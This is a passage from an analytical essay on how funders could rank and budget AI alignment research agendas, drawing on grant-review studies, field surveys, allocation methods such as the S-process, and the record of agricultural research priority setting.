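One solution is to show policymakers each program's consequences without its name. They could choose between a program that produces $10 million in benefits and helps 2,000 poor people and one that produces $8 million and helps 5,000, before learning which one is potato research. Anyone who wanted to change the weights after learning the names would have to give a reason.

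### Evidence from grant review

Much of the evidence on how experts judge work in their own field comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives out more than $30 billion a year, mostly on the advice of panels of about 20 scientists. Two to five members read each proposal closely and give preliminary scores. After a discussion, the whole panel scores the proposal from 1 (best) to 9, and the NIH funds proposals largely in order of their average scores.

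Danielle Li's 2017 study of these panels found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about proposals in their own area. Their knowledge slightly outweighed their bias, so a funder who excluded everyone with a connection to the field could make worse choices. Bias can also work against applicants. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) cites earlier research in which scientists judged proposals in their own field more harshly than others. A funder therefore can't correct for bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every insider's rating.

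Averaging also discards information about disagreement. To find out whether scientists would use this information, Carson and colleagues recruited biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants. Each researcher saw sets of four real project summaries, each with 30 invented reviewer scores, and ranked the four projects for funding. Because the scores were assigned at random, project quality could not explain any preference for divided reviews.

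The researchers preferred projects that divided the reviewers. They would accept an average score 0.1 points worse for an increase of 1 in the variance. Suppose half the reviewers give a proposal 8 and half give it 4, on a scale reversed so that 9 is best. At that rate, the researchers would value it as highly as one that every reviewer rated 6.4, although its average is 6. The preference was strongest among researchers whose own work was closest to the project. With a smaller budget, however, researchers tended to cut the projects on which reviewers disagreed.

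Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to scores from their own experiment and from earlier studies that imitated NIH review. On average, the closest experts' preferences would have reversed about 10% of funding decisions, and the whole sample's about 5%. The experiment shows what successful scientists would choose, but not whether divisive projects produce better science. Nobody has been able to check that with NIH records, because the agency does not give researchers the individual scores.

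Applicants also adapt to what reviewers believe. Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom showed in a 2021 model that reviewing proposals in advance discourages risky research, while reviewing finished work encourages it. They measured the value of a study by how much its result changes people's beliefs.

A simplified example shows why timing matters. Suppose an applicant is 80% sure of a hypothesis, reviewers give it a 10% chance, and an experiment would settle the question. The reviewers' belief will rise by 90 percentage points if the hypothesis is true and fall by 10 if it is false. The applicant expects this belief to change by 74 points on average, but the reviewers expect a change of 18. If everyone's belief were 50%, both would expect a change of 50 points.

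An applicant who will be judged on the finished work should choose the first question, but one who needs a grant should propose the second. Proposing the second is honest, but the funder never hears about the idea the applicant thought was best. An alignment researcher with an unpopular theory faces the same choice.

### A small field that rates itself

An alignment researcher may rate agendas in a survey, apply for a grant and advise a funder on someone else's application in the same year. Recruitment for the 2025 survey of research areas, for example, started with lead authors of papers in those areas.

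Another survey, in February 2026, shows how hard it can be to interpret the opinions of such a group. The organizers of a meeting for leading people in existential risk work asked attendees to rate, from −2 to +2, whether each problem should get less or more of the community's resources. Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. They most wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, which averaged +0.78. Takeover by a misaligned AI averaged −0.14, a slight preference for less work.

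One attendee objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of views, and guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The attendee also pointed out that several widely read memos for the meeting, some on the organizers' reading list, argued for more work on AI-enabled seizures of power.

The organizers accepted that the group leaned towards certain views, which they considered fair for a meeting on existential risk. They agreed that some people answered after reading the memos, but thought the effect was smaller than the objector suggested. They thought many people had probably answered before reading them, but did not have full data. Soon after the memos went online, attendees' votes determined which were prominent, and some of the organizers' original choices did poorly. If the survey recorded when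 people answered, comparing early and late responses would help show how much the memos affected the answers.

Selection probably also affected the forecasts. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and half of the attendees' median dates for it fell between 2031 and 2036. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of the median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Question wording and more than two years of progress in AI account for some of the difference, but a funder who took the attendees' five-year range as a measure of expert uncertainty would still be far too confident.

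The question about resources was also ambiguous. The objector suspected that some people had considered whether each area should grow, while others had imagined dividing a fixed budget. One respondent, who thought all the areas deserved much more support, had instead answered according to which were most neglected. A score of −1 for misalignment could therefore mean that the area should lose money, or only that other areas need money more. It would be clearer to ask respondents whether they would move $10 million from one named area to another.

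These objections concern who was invited, what people had read and how they understood a question. Any of these could have changed the averages even if everyone answered honestly, so none of the objections is evidence of gaming.

### Separating technical judgments from values

Alston and colleagues advise having policymakers set the weights and scientists only estimate the effects. Scientists then can't choose weights that suit a favorite program, but they can still inflate an estimate.

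Scientists who know the weights and their rivals' scores can also work out what estimate they need. In the economic surplus example, the theory program matched monitoring if its chance of success was 4.8%. That threshold is useful to the funder, but a theorist who sees it knows that an estimate of 5% is enough to beat monitoring. The funder should therefore collect the estimates before calculating the threshold.

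### Declaring interests

Gekker and colleagues disclosed a conflict of interest in their AI security study. Readers could tell from the disclosure which results to examine more carefully, but not whether the conflict had changed those results.

A funder can see how much the ranking depends on raters who work in an area by calculating each score with and without them. Suppose two interpretability researchers give interpretability a 5, and three outsiders give it 3, 3 and 4. The average is 4.0 with the insiders and 3.3 without them. The gap could come from bias or from knowledge that the outsiders lack, as Li's findings suggest, so the funder can't use it to determine which score is correct.

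An anonymous survey, like the one in 2025, can include a question about which areas people work in, but the answer might be enough to identify someone whose agenda has fewer than ten researchers.

### Comparing with past projects

A reference class is a set of similar past cases for checking a forecast. Alston and colleagues' graph of past harvests is a simple example. This check works whether the exaggeration is honest or strategic, because the planner doesn't need to know why an estimate is high.

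Planners can also use a reference class to correct for the winner's curse. If the real differences between programs are about as large as the errors in the estimates, planners should move each estimate halfway to the average of its class. In a class with an average yield gain of 10%, an estimate of 20% becomes 15%.

New areas of research have no such history, as the Independent Science and Partnership Council notes, and few alignment agendas have finished. People can also choose a reference class that favors their own view. A theorist might prefer to compare alignment theory with mathematics, where AI systems have recently solved dozens of open problems, and a critic might compare it with earlier attempts to define an AI system's goals. The funder should choose the reference class before asking for estimates.

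It may be more realistic to start by measuring something modest, such as the share of alignment projects that reach their own first-year milestones. The 60 projects that the Alignment Project funded in its first round could provide early data. This would help estimate a project's chance of success, but not how much harm success would prevent.

### Scoring forecasts

Alston and colleagues also recommend comparing scientists' forecasts with what their programs later achieve. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. Researchers who think their project has a 20% chance of success expect a score of 0.16 if they report 20%, and 0.32 if they claim 60%.

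Exaggeration therefore tends to worsen researchers' scores, but they may accept that if claiming 60% wins a $5 million grant. The score only matters if funders look at it before awarding the next grant. It also takes many forecasts to judge one person. If a researcher gives ten projects a 50% chance each and only three succeed, this could easily be bad luck, since even a perfectly accurate forecaster would see three or fewer successes 17% of the time.

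Funders can get more forecasts by asking researchers about other people's projects that are already funded. Researchers have less to gain from exaggerating about these projects, and funders can find out whose judgment is good before relying on it for new applications.

The delay before results is harder to avoid. The full benefits of agricultural research may take decades to appear, so the Independent Science and Partnership Council wanted programs to define intermediate outcomes, such as higher maize yields in a target area, and monitor progress towards them. An alignment funder could ask experts to predict whether a method will detect deception in a leading model at a stated rate within two years. Accurate predictions would be good evidence of the experts' technical judgment, but much weaker evidence that they can predict how much the method would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

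### Reporting disagreement

Publishing the spread of ratings is probably the easiest of these remedies, and it can change what a funder infers from an average. At the 2026 meeting, the slight average preference for less work on misaligned AI (−0.14) came almost entirely from people who expected artificial general intelligence after 2032. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more work, so the average would mislead a funder who expects it in 2030.

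Carson and colleagues give funders a reason to look at divisive proposals, but an automatic bonus for disagreement would be easy to exploit. Suppose four reviewers give a proposal 5 out of 9, and a fifth, who is a former colleague of the applicant, gives it 9. The average is 5.8. Adding 0.1 for each unit of variance raises the score to 6.06, which puts the proposal above one that all five reviewers rated 6.

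It would be safer to use disagreement to decide which proposals need another look. The funder could ask the highest and lowest raters to explain their scores and to name a result that would change their minds. If the raters agree on an experiment that could settle the question, the funder can pay for that experiment first.

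## From a ranking to a budget

Suppose everybody trusts a foundation's ranking of five agendas, which puts monitoring first and theory last. The foundation still has to decide whether to give monitoring $90 million of its $100 million or only $25 million. The best division depends on each agenda's marginal return (the extra benefit from the next dollar spent on it), which can't be read from a ranking.

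### The value of the next dollar

Suppose that spending R million dollars on the leading agenda produces a benefit of 12 ln(1 + R), and spending the same amount on the runner-up produces 8 ln(1 + R). The leader produces 50% more benefit for any given sum, but a funder with $10 million should still divide the money between the two.

| Leader ($ million) | Runner-up ($ million) | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
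| 10 | 0 | 28.8 |
| 6.2 | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 35.8 |
| 0 | 10 | 19.2 |

Once the leader has $10 million, another million would add only 1.0 to the benefit, while the runner-up's first million would add 5.5. As in the congruence calculation, the best split is where another dollar would add the same benefit to either one. Extra money adds benefit at a rate of 12/(1 + R) for the leader and 8/(1 + R) for the runner-up. With $10 million to spend, these rates are equal when the leader gets $6.2 million and the runner-up $3.8 million.

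At that split, the leader still has the higher average output per million, 3.8 against 3.3. A funder who compared averages would move more money to the leader and lower the total. If nobody else funds either agenda, however, a donor with $500,000 or less should give it all to the leader, because each of the leader's first 500,000 dollars adds more than the runner-up's first dollar.

Dividing the money equally loses only about 1% of the possible benefit, so with returns like these a funder doesn't need precise estimates. With other curves, a poor split can lose much more. Suppose the leading agenda's benefit is 12(1 − e^(−R)), which levels off at 12 because few people can do the work. The leader's first dollar is still worth 50% more than the runner-up's, but the best split is now $2.5 million for the leader and $7.5 million for the runner-up. Keeping the earlier split would lose 13% of the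 possible benefit.

The 2025 survey of AI safety research used a single sum of $10 million, so it could not distinguish between these two cases. A better survey would ask what the first $10 million would achieve, then the next $10 million, then the next $50 million. The interview forms that Alston and colleagues provide come close to this because they cover more than one level of spending.

### What people do with scores and money

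Without estimates of marginal returns, a committee usually looks at the scores and divides the money by judgment. Krieger and Nanda (2021), in *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?*, observed this step at one of the world's largest pharmaceutical companies, which was running a contest for ideas too radical for its normal funding. Employees watched teams present 12 projects in three sessions and scored each project from 1 to 5 on five criteria. At the end of a session, 61 participants divided an imaginary $100 among its four projects, with their own weighted scores in front of them.

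The projects' average scores ranged only from 3.3 to 4.0. The middle half of the allocations ranged from $4.50 to $43.50, but if participants had divided the money in proportion to their scores, most projects would have received between $20 and $30 from each person. The difference is not necessarily a mistake, because ordinal scores cannot show how much money each project deserves.

But participants also changed the order of the projects. In about 45% of cases, a project's rank by money differed from its rank by score. Projects that they had rated high on potential impact but low on feasibility or speed received less money than their overall scores predicted. The shortfall was about $9.50, compared with an average allocation of $25, when a participant had given a project 5 for its potential to transform the field and 1 for the time it would take to build a prototype. Participants did this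 even though the company had told them to give transformational potential three times the normal weight.

Krieger and Nanda don't know how the projects turned out, so the participants may have been right. Still, many people would describe alignment theory the same way, as potentially very valuable and hard to carry out. If a funder asks experts to rate tractability and then lets them divide the money freely, the experts could count theory's difficulty against it twice, in the ratings and again in the budget.

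### Mathematical programming

In mathematical programming, a planner specifies an objective to maximize and the constraints a budget must satisfy, and a computer finds the best budget within those constraints. Alston and colleagues cover versions with one objective and with several.

Suppose an institute has $10 million and 32 scientists. Every million dollars of maize research needs five scientists and produces $6 million in benefits. Every million of potato research needs two scientists and produces $4 million. If x is spending on maize and y is spending on potatoes, in millions, the planner's problem is to maximize

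6x + 4y

subject to x + y ≤ 10 and 5x + 2y ≤ 32.

The best split is $4 million for maize and $6 million for potatoes, which gives a benefit of $48 million. A planner who funded the higher-ranked crop first would run out of scientists after spending $6.4 million on maize, leave $3.6 million unspent, and get a benefit of $38.4 million.

The solution also includes shadow prices, which measure how much the total would rise if the institute had a little more of each scarce resource. Another million dollars would add about $2.7 million, and another scientist about $670,000. The extra million would add less than a million dollars normally does on either crop, because the institute can only staff new potato work by taking scientists away from maize. Coefficient Giving, whose main constraint is staff time, could use the same calculation to estimate the value of another grantmaker.

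With two objectives, there is usually no single best budget. Suppose each million dollars spent on maize helps 1,000 poor people, and each million spent on potatoes helps 3,000. The budget above helps 22,000 people. Spending everything on potatoes helps 30,000 but lowers the benefit to $40 million. The budgets between these two form a trade-off curve, along which each additional person helped reduces the benefit by $1,000. Planners can trace such a curve by solving the problem with different weights on the objectives. Policymakers can then choose a point on it without first saying how much they value each objective.

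Alston and colleagues also mark an ideal point, which combines the best attainable result for each objective. In this example, it would be $48 million in benefits and 30,000 people helped. No budget reaches it, so a planner may look for the one that comes closest. Which one is closest depends on the units, as in scoring.

A model with constant returns can also produce sudden jumps in the recommended budget. A funder who values helping one more person at $900 would choose the mixed budget, and one who values it at $1,100 would spend everything on potatoes. Planners can avoid this by dividing each program into steps with falling returns, but then they need more data. For five alignment agendas with three spending steps each, two objectives and three scarce resources, they would need 75 estimates, almost none of which exist today. The method is probably more useful to alignment funders for showing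 which resources limit them than for recommending a budget, since people who can't agree on the benefits of theory research may still agree on how many theorists there are.

### How plant breeders respond to weak evidence

Better information should help a funder concentrate money on the best programs. Trachtman, Kramer and do Nascimento Miguel (2024), in *Market Information and R&D Investment under Ambiguity*, tested whether professionals use such information well. They recruited 199 people who work in plant breeding, mostly in South Asia and Africa. About 61% were breeders and 25% other natural scientists. The International Food Policy Research Institute published the study as a discussion paper in December 2024, and no journal version seems to have followed.

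In each of 12 online rounds, participants divided a budget between two breeding pipelines for new crop varieties. A pipeline paid $30 if the market valued its varieties highly and $10 if it valued them only moderately. A participant who put 60% into a pipeline that paid $30 and 40% into one that paid $10 would earn 60% of $30 plus 40% of $10, or $22. The researchers paid each participant for one round chosen at random, plus $20 for taking part.

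In one round participants knew nothing about the pipelines' chances of success, and in another they knew the exact chances. In six more they received estimates, and knew each one's source, margin of error and any bias. A precise estimate came from a study of 2,000 farmers and was within 10 percentage points of the truth. An imprecise one came from about 20 farmers or other people in the market, and could be wrong by 30 points. Some estimates were also biased, because the people consulted about one pipeline were richer than the average farmer or served richer customers, which raised that pipeline's estimate by about 5 points.

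Trachtman and colleagues measured concentration as the gap between the two pipelines' shares of the budget. With no information, the average gap was 19 percentage points, roughly a 60–40 split. It was 44 points when participants knew the exact chances and 36 when they had estimates. After adjusting for differences between participants and rounds, knowing the exact chances widened the gap by 25 points and estimates widened it by 15. The next table shows the effect of each kind of estimate compared with no information.

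| Information | Increase in the gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One precise, unbiased estimate | 18.6 |
| One precise, biased estimate | 18.3 |
| One imprecise, unbiased estimate | 22.7 |
| One imprecise, biased estimate | 26.1 |
| Two imprecise, unbiased estimates | 8.5 |
| One imprecise, unbiased and one precise, biased | 21.7 |

Participants concentrated their money most when they had the worst information. They seem to have taken the estimates at face value. After adjusting for the true difference between the two pipelines, the researchers found that participants moved about 2.5% of the budget from one to the other when the estimates were 10 points further apart. Imprecise estimates are often far apart by chance, so they led to larger shifts. Social scientists made the same mistake as breeders, though the study included only about 18 social scientists.

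Putting all the money into one pipeline can be reasonable even when the evidence is weak. Earnings in this experiment rose in direct proportion to the amount invested, so a participant who cared only about average earnings should have put everything into the pipeline that looked better. Most participants hedged, which makes sense for people who dislike risk, but then they should have hedged more when the estimates were less precise. Precise estimates of 70% and 40% would mean the first pipeline is certainly better, but if the estimates are imprecise, the true chances could be 45% and 65%. Real research budgets also have diminishing returns, which the experiment left out, and this gives funders another reason to divide the money.

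In the last four rounds, participants could buy estimates with tokens that would otherwise have raised their earnings. When all the estimates cost the same and participants could afford only one, 93% bought one, but only 44% of the buyers chose the precise, unbiased kind. Some had misunderstood the task, but even among those who answered at least six of seven comprehension questions correctly, 46% chose a worse estimate. Participants worried more about bias than about imprecision. When the precise, unbiased estimate cost twice as much as an imprecise one, 46% bought it and 41% bought a single imprecise one. When the cheaper alternative was biased, 56% bought the precise, unbiased estimate and 30% bought a biased one.

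An alignment funder who reads a ranking in which three people rated each top area is in much the same position as a breeder who has talked to 20 farmers. Participants were especially cautious when two imprecise estimates disagreed about which pipeline was better. As an inexpensive precaution, a funder might therefore ask two separate groups of experts to rank the agendas and compare the rankings before dividing the money.

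### Dividing money without agreed probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, a funder may be tempted to hold money back. Suppose one grant has a 10% chance of success, and another has a chance that is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. The overall chance is the same, but many people prefer the first grant because they know the odds. Flammer, Giroux and colleagues (2025) prove in *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions* that, under fairly general conditions, people with this preference will reject some investments with unknown odds that they would accept with equivalent known odds, but never the reverse. A foundation that reacts this way will underfund new agendas because their odds are unknown.

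Equal shares are the simplest alternative. They require no forecasts, and they were close to the best budget in the example with two agendas. But, as with congruence, splitting an agenda raises its share. If the funder lists interpretability's fourteen lines of work separately, interpretability gets 78% of the money instead of 20%.

Equal shares can also leave every agenda with too little. If a useful research team costs at least $4 million and a funder divides $10 million equally among five agendas, each gets $2 million and none can hire a team. A funder can instead guarantee each agenda a minimum viable budget, enough to keep a competent group working, and divide the rest according to its best estimates. A foundation with $100 million might guarantee $5 million to each of five agendas and debate only how to divide the other $75 million. If it later decides to spend more on theory, it will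 already have some theorists to build on. However, the guarantee costs more as the list grows, and like precedence, it can protect an agenda whose researchers have run out of ideas.

#### Minimizing the largest regret

A funder who can describe the competing views, but not say how likely each is to be right, can try to limit how badly its decision could turn out. Suppose the dispute is whether monitoring will still work on very capable AI systems. The table uses invented figures for each agenda's benefit, which is the percentage of expected harm it would prevent if it received the whole budget. Regret is how far an agenda's benefit falls short of the best agenda's under the same view.

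| Agenda | Benefit if monitoring works | Benefit if it fails | Regret if it works | Regret if it fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Interpretability | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Theory | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Interpretability has the smallest maximum regret, 4, although it isn't the best choice under either view. If benefits are proportional to spending, dividing the money equally among the three agendas also has a maximum regret of 4. Putting one ninth of the money into monitoring and the rest into interpretability lowers the maximum regret to 3.6.

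The funder doesn't have to estimate how likely monitoring is to work, which is attractive when experts disagree. But the funder may lose a lot by ignoring evidence it has. Interpretability has the highest expected benefit only if the chance that monitoring works is between 43% and 56%. At 80%, monitoring has an expected benefit of 8, compared with 5.8 for interpretability.

An option that the funder rejects can also change the result. Suppose somebody proposes having AI systems do alignment research while people monitor them. This would prevent 16% of the harm if monitoring works and add 4% if it fails. The largest regrets become 8 for monitoring, 10 for interpretability, 14 for theory and 12 for the new proposal, so the funder should now choose monitoring, even though nothing about monitoring or interpretability has changed. A regret table is therefore better for finding agendas that do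 tolerably well under every view than for choosing the winner.

#### Parallel bets

A funder who can learn along the way can start several agendas cheaply and continue only the promising ones. Suppose six approaches to a theory problem each have a 25% chance of being sound. For each approach, finding out whether it is sound costs $2 million, and finishing the work costs another $8 million. With $20 million, a funder could pay for two approaches in full, with a 44% chance that at least one is sound. Or the funder could spend $12 million on the early stage of all six and use the remaining $8 million to finish one that proves sound, which raises the chance of success to 82%.

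This advantage depends on how well early results distinguish sound approaches from unsound ones. Suppose a sound approach looks promising after the early stage 80% of the time, and an unsound one looks promising 20% of the time. The chance of finishing a sound approach falls to about 53%. If the early results don't help tell them apart, the chance is 25%, and the funder should have backed two approaches in full. Alignment researchers often disagree about whether an agenda has made progress, so a funder should settle what would count as a good early result before funding the early work.

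Pauses between stages also reduce expected value if a deadline is near. With a median deadline three years away, six months of deliberation loses about 11% of that value. A funder can avoid some of this loss by deciding while the early work is still finishing. Resolution's $160 million grant is staged in a weaker sense, because the conditional part depends on the organization's ability to use the money rather than on whether its research looks promising.

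### Agendas that depend on each other

All these calculations treat each agenda's benefit as independent of the others'. But some agendas are complements, meaning each is worth more if the other succeeds. For example, a test that reveals a dangerous capability may prevent nothing until someone can control the model, and people may not use a control method until a test shows they need it. If a funder rates each agenda assuming the other will fail, both may rank near the bottom, even though funding them together would be the best choice.

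Other agendas are substitutes. Suppose two monitoring methods each catch 80% of the harmful actions that AI agents attempt. If their misses are independent, using both catches 96%. If they miss the same actions, the second method adds nothing. Rating each method separately would give the same high scores in both cases.

Shared assumptions are harder to notice. Suppose two agendas each have a 40% chance of success. If their chances are independent, at least one will succeed 64% of the time. Now suppose both agendas can succeed only if future models reason in words that people can read. There is a 50% chance that models will do so, and if they do, each agenda has an independent 80% chance of success. Each agenda still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now only 48%. Adding more agendas with the same requirement cannot raise that chance above 50%.

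In that situation, a funder who has already backed one of these agendas should prefer a weaker one that does not share the assumption, even though a ranking by chance of success would put it last. Adding an independent agenda with only a 20% chance of success would raise the chance of at least one success from 40% to 52%, while adding the second of the original pair would raise it to 48%.

Asking experts about every combination is impractical for a long list. Five agendas form only ten pairs, but the 105 areas in the 2025 survey form 5,460. A funder could instead ask the people working on each agenda to name the two or three assumptions without which their work would be useless. If most of the budget depends on one assumption, the funder has a good reason to fund a lower-ranked agenda that doesn't depend on it.

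### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Jaan Tallinn on his donations, has evaluators estimate marginal returns directly. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that twelve evaluators, called recommenders, each specified how much value further money for each application would add at different levels of funding. They discussed and revised their judgments during the round. Tallinn made similar estimates of the value of letting each recommender direct more of his money. The "S" in "S-Process" stands for simulation, because the software lets everyone see what budget would result from different inputs.

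According to Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), an algorithm then distributes money for each recommender in turn, using that person's marginal values to decide where it goes. Suppose two recommenders each have $2 million and give it out $1 million at a time. The table shows how much each recommender values the first and second million given to each of three agendas.

| Agenda | Recommender A: first, second | Recommender B: first, second | Average: first, second |
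|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 10, 6 | 2, 1 | 6, 3.5 |
| Interpretability | 7, 3 | 6, 3 | 6.5, 3 |
| Theory | 1, 0 | 9, 5 | 5, 2.5 |

A first chooses monitoring, B chooses theory, A chooses interpretability, and B chooses theory again. Theory receives $2 million and the other two receive $1 million each. If the recommenders had averaged their values and funded the four best uses, monitoring would have received $2 million and theory $1 million.

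The fund intends this effect. It says the process generally favors "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that everyone likes. This is a sensible way to fund several approaches in parallel under deep uncertainty, because recommenders who disagree about the alignment problem can each back the work they think is best.

In 2025 the fund also added a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's values. It directed $3.6 million of the $34.3 million recommended in that round. Two AI safety research organizations show how much the choice between enthusiasm and averages can matter. Principles of Intelligence was recommended for just over $1 million, almost all of it from the three recommenders on one track and none from the simulated recommender. FAR AI was recommended for $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the simulated recommender.

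The fund can also use marginal values to recalculate the budget when the total changes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), published for other donors, simulates how recommenders would have allocated an additional $5 million or $15 million. With $5 million more, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI would have received $360,000 and METR, which evaluates dangerous capabilities, $220,000. With $15 million more, the association would have received $510,000 and METR $1.21 million. No fixed ranking of the two could have produced both budgets. Part of the change may reflect which recommenders controlled the extra money, since the fund had to extrapolate Tallinn's trust in them beyond the first $5 million.

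The process deals less well with agendas that need a large minimum budget. If an organization's first million dollars is worth little and its fifth is worth a great deal, an algorithm that always puts the next dollar where it adds the most value may never fund the organization beyond the first million. Separate curves for each application also cannot represent complements or shared assumptions. Recommenders can raise these in discussion and adjust their numbers, but the software will not detect that ten popular applications would all fail for the same reason.

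Favoring enthusiasm also lets a project get money when other recommenders think funding it is a mistake. The fund lets them object publicly and marks the recommendation with an asterisk for each objection, up to two. In 2025 Ovelle Bio, a company that at least two recommenders publicly opposed, was still in line for $667,000. Public objections warn other donors but don't reduce the grant. One person's excitement is a weak reason to fund a project that might do serious harm, for instance by speeding up dangerous capabilities.

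The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants for 2026 that a round takes six to eight months. It expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million that year. Applicants can get smaller "speculation grants" within about a month of approval, and nearly all the applications that recommenders evaluate have received one. The recommenders judge organizations and projects rather than whole agendas, so a foundation with $100 million would have to adapt the method. It could ask each recommender for five curves, one per agenda, and let specialists choose the individual grants.

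## The record of formal priority setting

Agricultural planners have had formal methods since the 1960s, which should be long enough to learn whether they work. Judging that requires evidence on whether research organizations used the methods, whether their budgets changed as a result, and whether their research then achieved more. An institute can spend months scoring its programs and leave its budget unchanged. It can also follow its ranking and do worse than before if the estimates behind the ranking were poor.

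### How widely planners used formal methods

IAASTD, an international assessment of agricultural research, found in 2009 that planners used formal methods only occasionally, and methods with several criteria even less often. Its chapter on investment attributes this to cost, time, and effects on health, poverty and the environment that are hard or impossible to measure. The chapter cites the 1995 textbook by Alston and colleagues for this finding and gives no count of institutes, so the finding is best read as the impression of people who knew the field well.

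IAASTD adds that formal models were becoming more common in richer countries, while many poorer ones lacked analysts with the skills to use them. IAASTD itself had to advise governments on where to invest, but its experts chose not to weight their criteria formally because they thought scoring models still had unsolved problems.

Some CGIAR centers tried formal methods and then moved away from them. *Prioritizing agricultural research for development*, a 2009 collection edited by Raitzer and Norton, gathers accounts of such exercises. The chapter by Ndjeunga and Bantilan covers ICRISAT, which ranked its research themes partly by economic benefit in the 1990s and later switched to simple scores. By the time of the book, it had gone back to following precedent, and managers usually raised or cut all themes' budgets by the same proportion.

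The CGIAR as a whole was not much more consistent. In 2012, twenty years after the CGIAR's advisory committee scored the developing world's regions and crops, the Independent Science and Partnership Council found that the network had not systematically set priorities beyond the initial choice of its 15 new research programs.

### Whether the rankings moved money

The CGIAR's 1992 exercise is the best-documented attempt to connect scores to budgets, and it changed little for crops. The committee deliberately set its priorities without reference to current spending, then compared the two. McCalla and Ryan report a high level of agreement for research on individual commodities. The agreement was loose in places. Wheat and barley, for example, received about four percentage points more of the money than their scores implied.

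Even close agreement would be hard to interpret. It could mean that the existing budgets were already sensible. But some agreement was to be expected whatever the merits of either budget, because the committee had been comparing crop budgets with the value of production since long before 1992, and the new scores also included production value.

American scoring exercises left even less evidence of influence. In 1966 the US Department of Agriculture and the state universities scored lines of research for the whole country. In *Estimates of Potential Returns from Added Research Budget*, Easter and Norton (1976) explain that the scores drew attention to aspects of problems that people might have overlooked, but that nobody used them to calculate budgets. Agricultural experiment stations, which are state-run research institutes, later tried scoring in Iowa and North Carolina. Iowa's exercise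 was among the first to consider a project's chance of success explicitly, and North Carolina's ranked the areas to emphasize over the next five years. Easter and Norton describe both exercises but don't record how either station spent its money afterward.

The International Potato Center offers a clearer case, because it had to make cuts. Between 1991 and 1993 it went from ten programs to six and from eight regional offices to five, and lost 30% of its staff. According to *25 Years of International Potato Research* (1996), its scientists ranked every project by expected benefits, likely adoption, chance of success and effect on natural resources, so that the center could absorb the reductions. Late blight, a disease that destroys potato crops, topped a published sample of the results. The ranking was plainly useful here, but measuring how much it changed would also require knowing what budget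 managers would have chosen without it.

*A Case Study of Research Prioritization in an Agricultural Experiment Station* (Connor, 1991) describes an American station that carried priority setting through to project funding. Teams of scientists proposed projects and budgets to meet the state's research needs, and the director made the final decisions. This shows that a ranking can influence funding when the person who controls the budget takes part.

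In many organizations, outside funders controlled much of the spending. Fuglie (2008), in *Experience of the International Potato Center*, reports that a second assessment in 2005 and 2006 found too little investment in sweet potatoes and too much emphasis on the Andes. The center had limited room to respond because its real resources were falling and donors had restricted much of their money to particular purposes. Bantilan and Keatinge report that the share of unrestricted funding had been falling across the CGIAR since the late 1980s. In the United States, the National Academies note that Congress adds research projects every year for largely political reasons.

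A foundation that controls its own budget has fewer of these constraints, so agriculture's record probably understates how much a ranking could influence alignment funding. It may also understate the other benefits of the process. Bantilan and Keatinge list several claimed benefits, including clearer objectives, fewer misunderstandings among staff and a better defense against donors with other priorities. An institute could get all of these without reallocating any money, but the claims come from advocates of formal planning and are difficult to test.

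### Forecasts and outcomes

McCalla and Ryan noticed that planners can check some methods against later events and not others. An economic surplus forecast includes estimates of how long the research will take, how much it will reduce costs and what share of farmers will adopt the result. A planner who predicted that 40% of farmers would adopt a variety can find out that only 10% did and lower the next estimate. The CGIAR's 1992 scores came from figures such as farm production, poverty and usable land. Planners could later check whether Africa had received its recommended share of the money, but even the failure of every African project would not have shown that any score was wrong.

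The 2025 survey of AI safety research can be partly checked. Its tractability ratings concern what an extra $10 million would achieve within two years, a period that ends in March 2027 for the last respondents. But O'Brien and colleagues did not specify what would count as a significant advance in each area, so anyone checking the ratings now would have to choose a standard after seeing the results.

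Published comparisons of forecasts with outcomes are scarce, even where the forecasts were specific. Ndjeunga and Bantilan write that ICRISAT tested its assumptions about yields, delays and adoption against what happened, and they describe a database for this purpose, but they don't report any forecast alongside its outcome. The Department of Agriculture and Food Western Australia also studies completed projects to assess proposed ones better. A review of policy research at ACIAR, Australia's agency for agricultural research abroad, tabulated the returns that project participants expected beforehand, but a comparison would also need the actual returns.

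The International Potato Center's record comes closest to a comparison of priorities with later results, though it contains no numerical forecasts. Fuglie lists 13 major priorities from the center's 1995–96 assessment and, separately, the projects that later disappointed because few people adopted the results. Three of the 13 priorities were among the disappointments: storing potatoes without refrigeration, small-scale processing of sweet potatoes, and new sweet potato products. A fourth disappointment, growing potatoes from true seed instead of tubers, was in the 1992 sample of priorities.

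| Project | Earlier assessment | Why adoption was low |
|---|---|---|
| Potato storage without refrigeration | Major priority, 1995–96 | High fixed cost |
| Sweet potato processing and products | Major priorities, 1995–96 | Expensive raw material, poor fit with markets |
| True potato seed | In a sample of ranked projects, 1992 | High cost, suited to few environments |

The center eventually handed these three projects over to others. Fuglie does not report how the other ten of the 13 did, so the three disappointments don't give a failure rate, and a project that disappoints may still have been worth choosing. All three ran into difficulty because of what the technology cost or where it worked, which suggests that the planners' estimates of adoption were their weakest. An alignment funder able to check only one kind of forecast might reasonably start with adoption.

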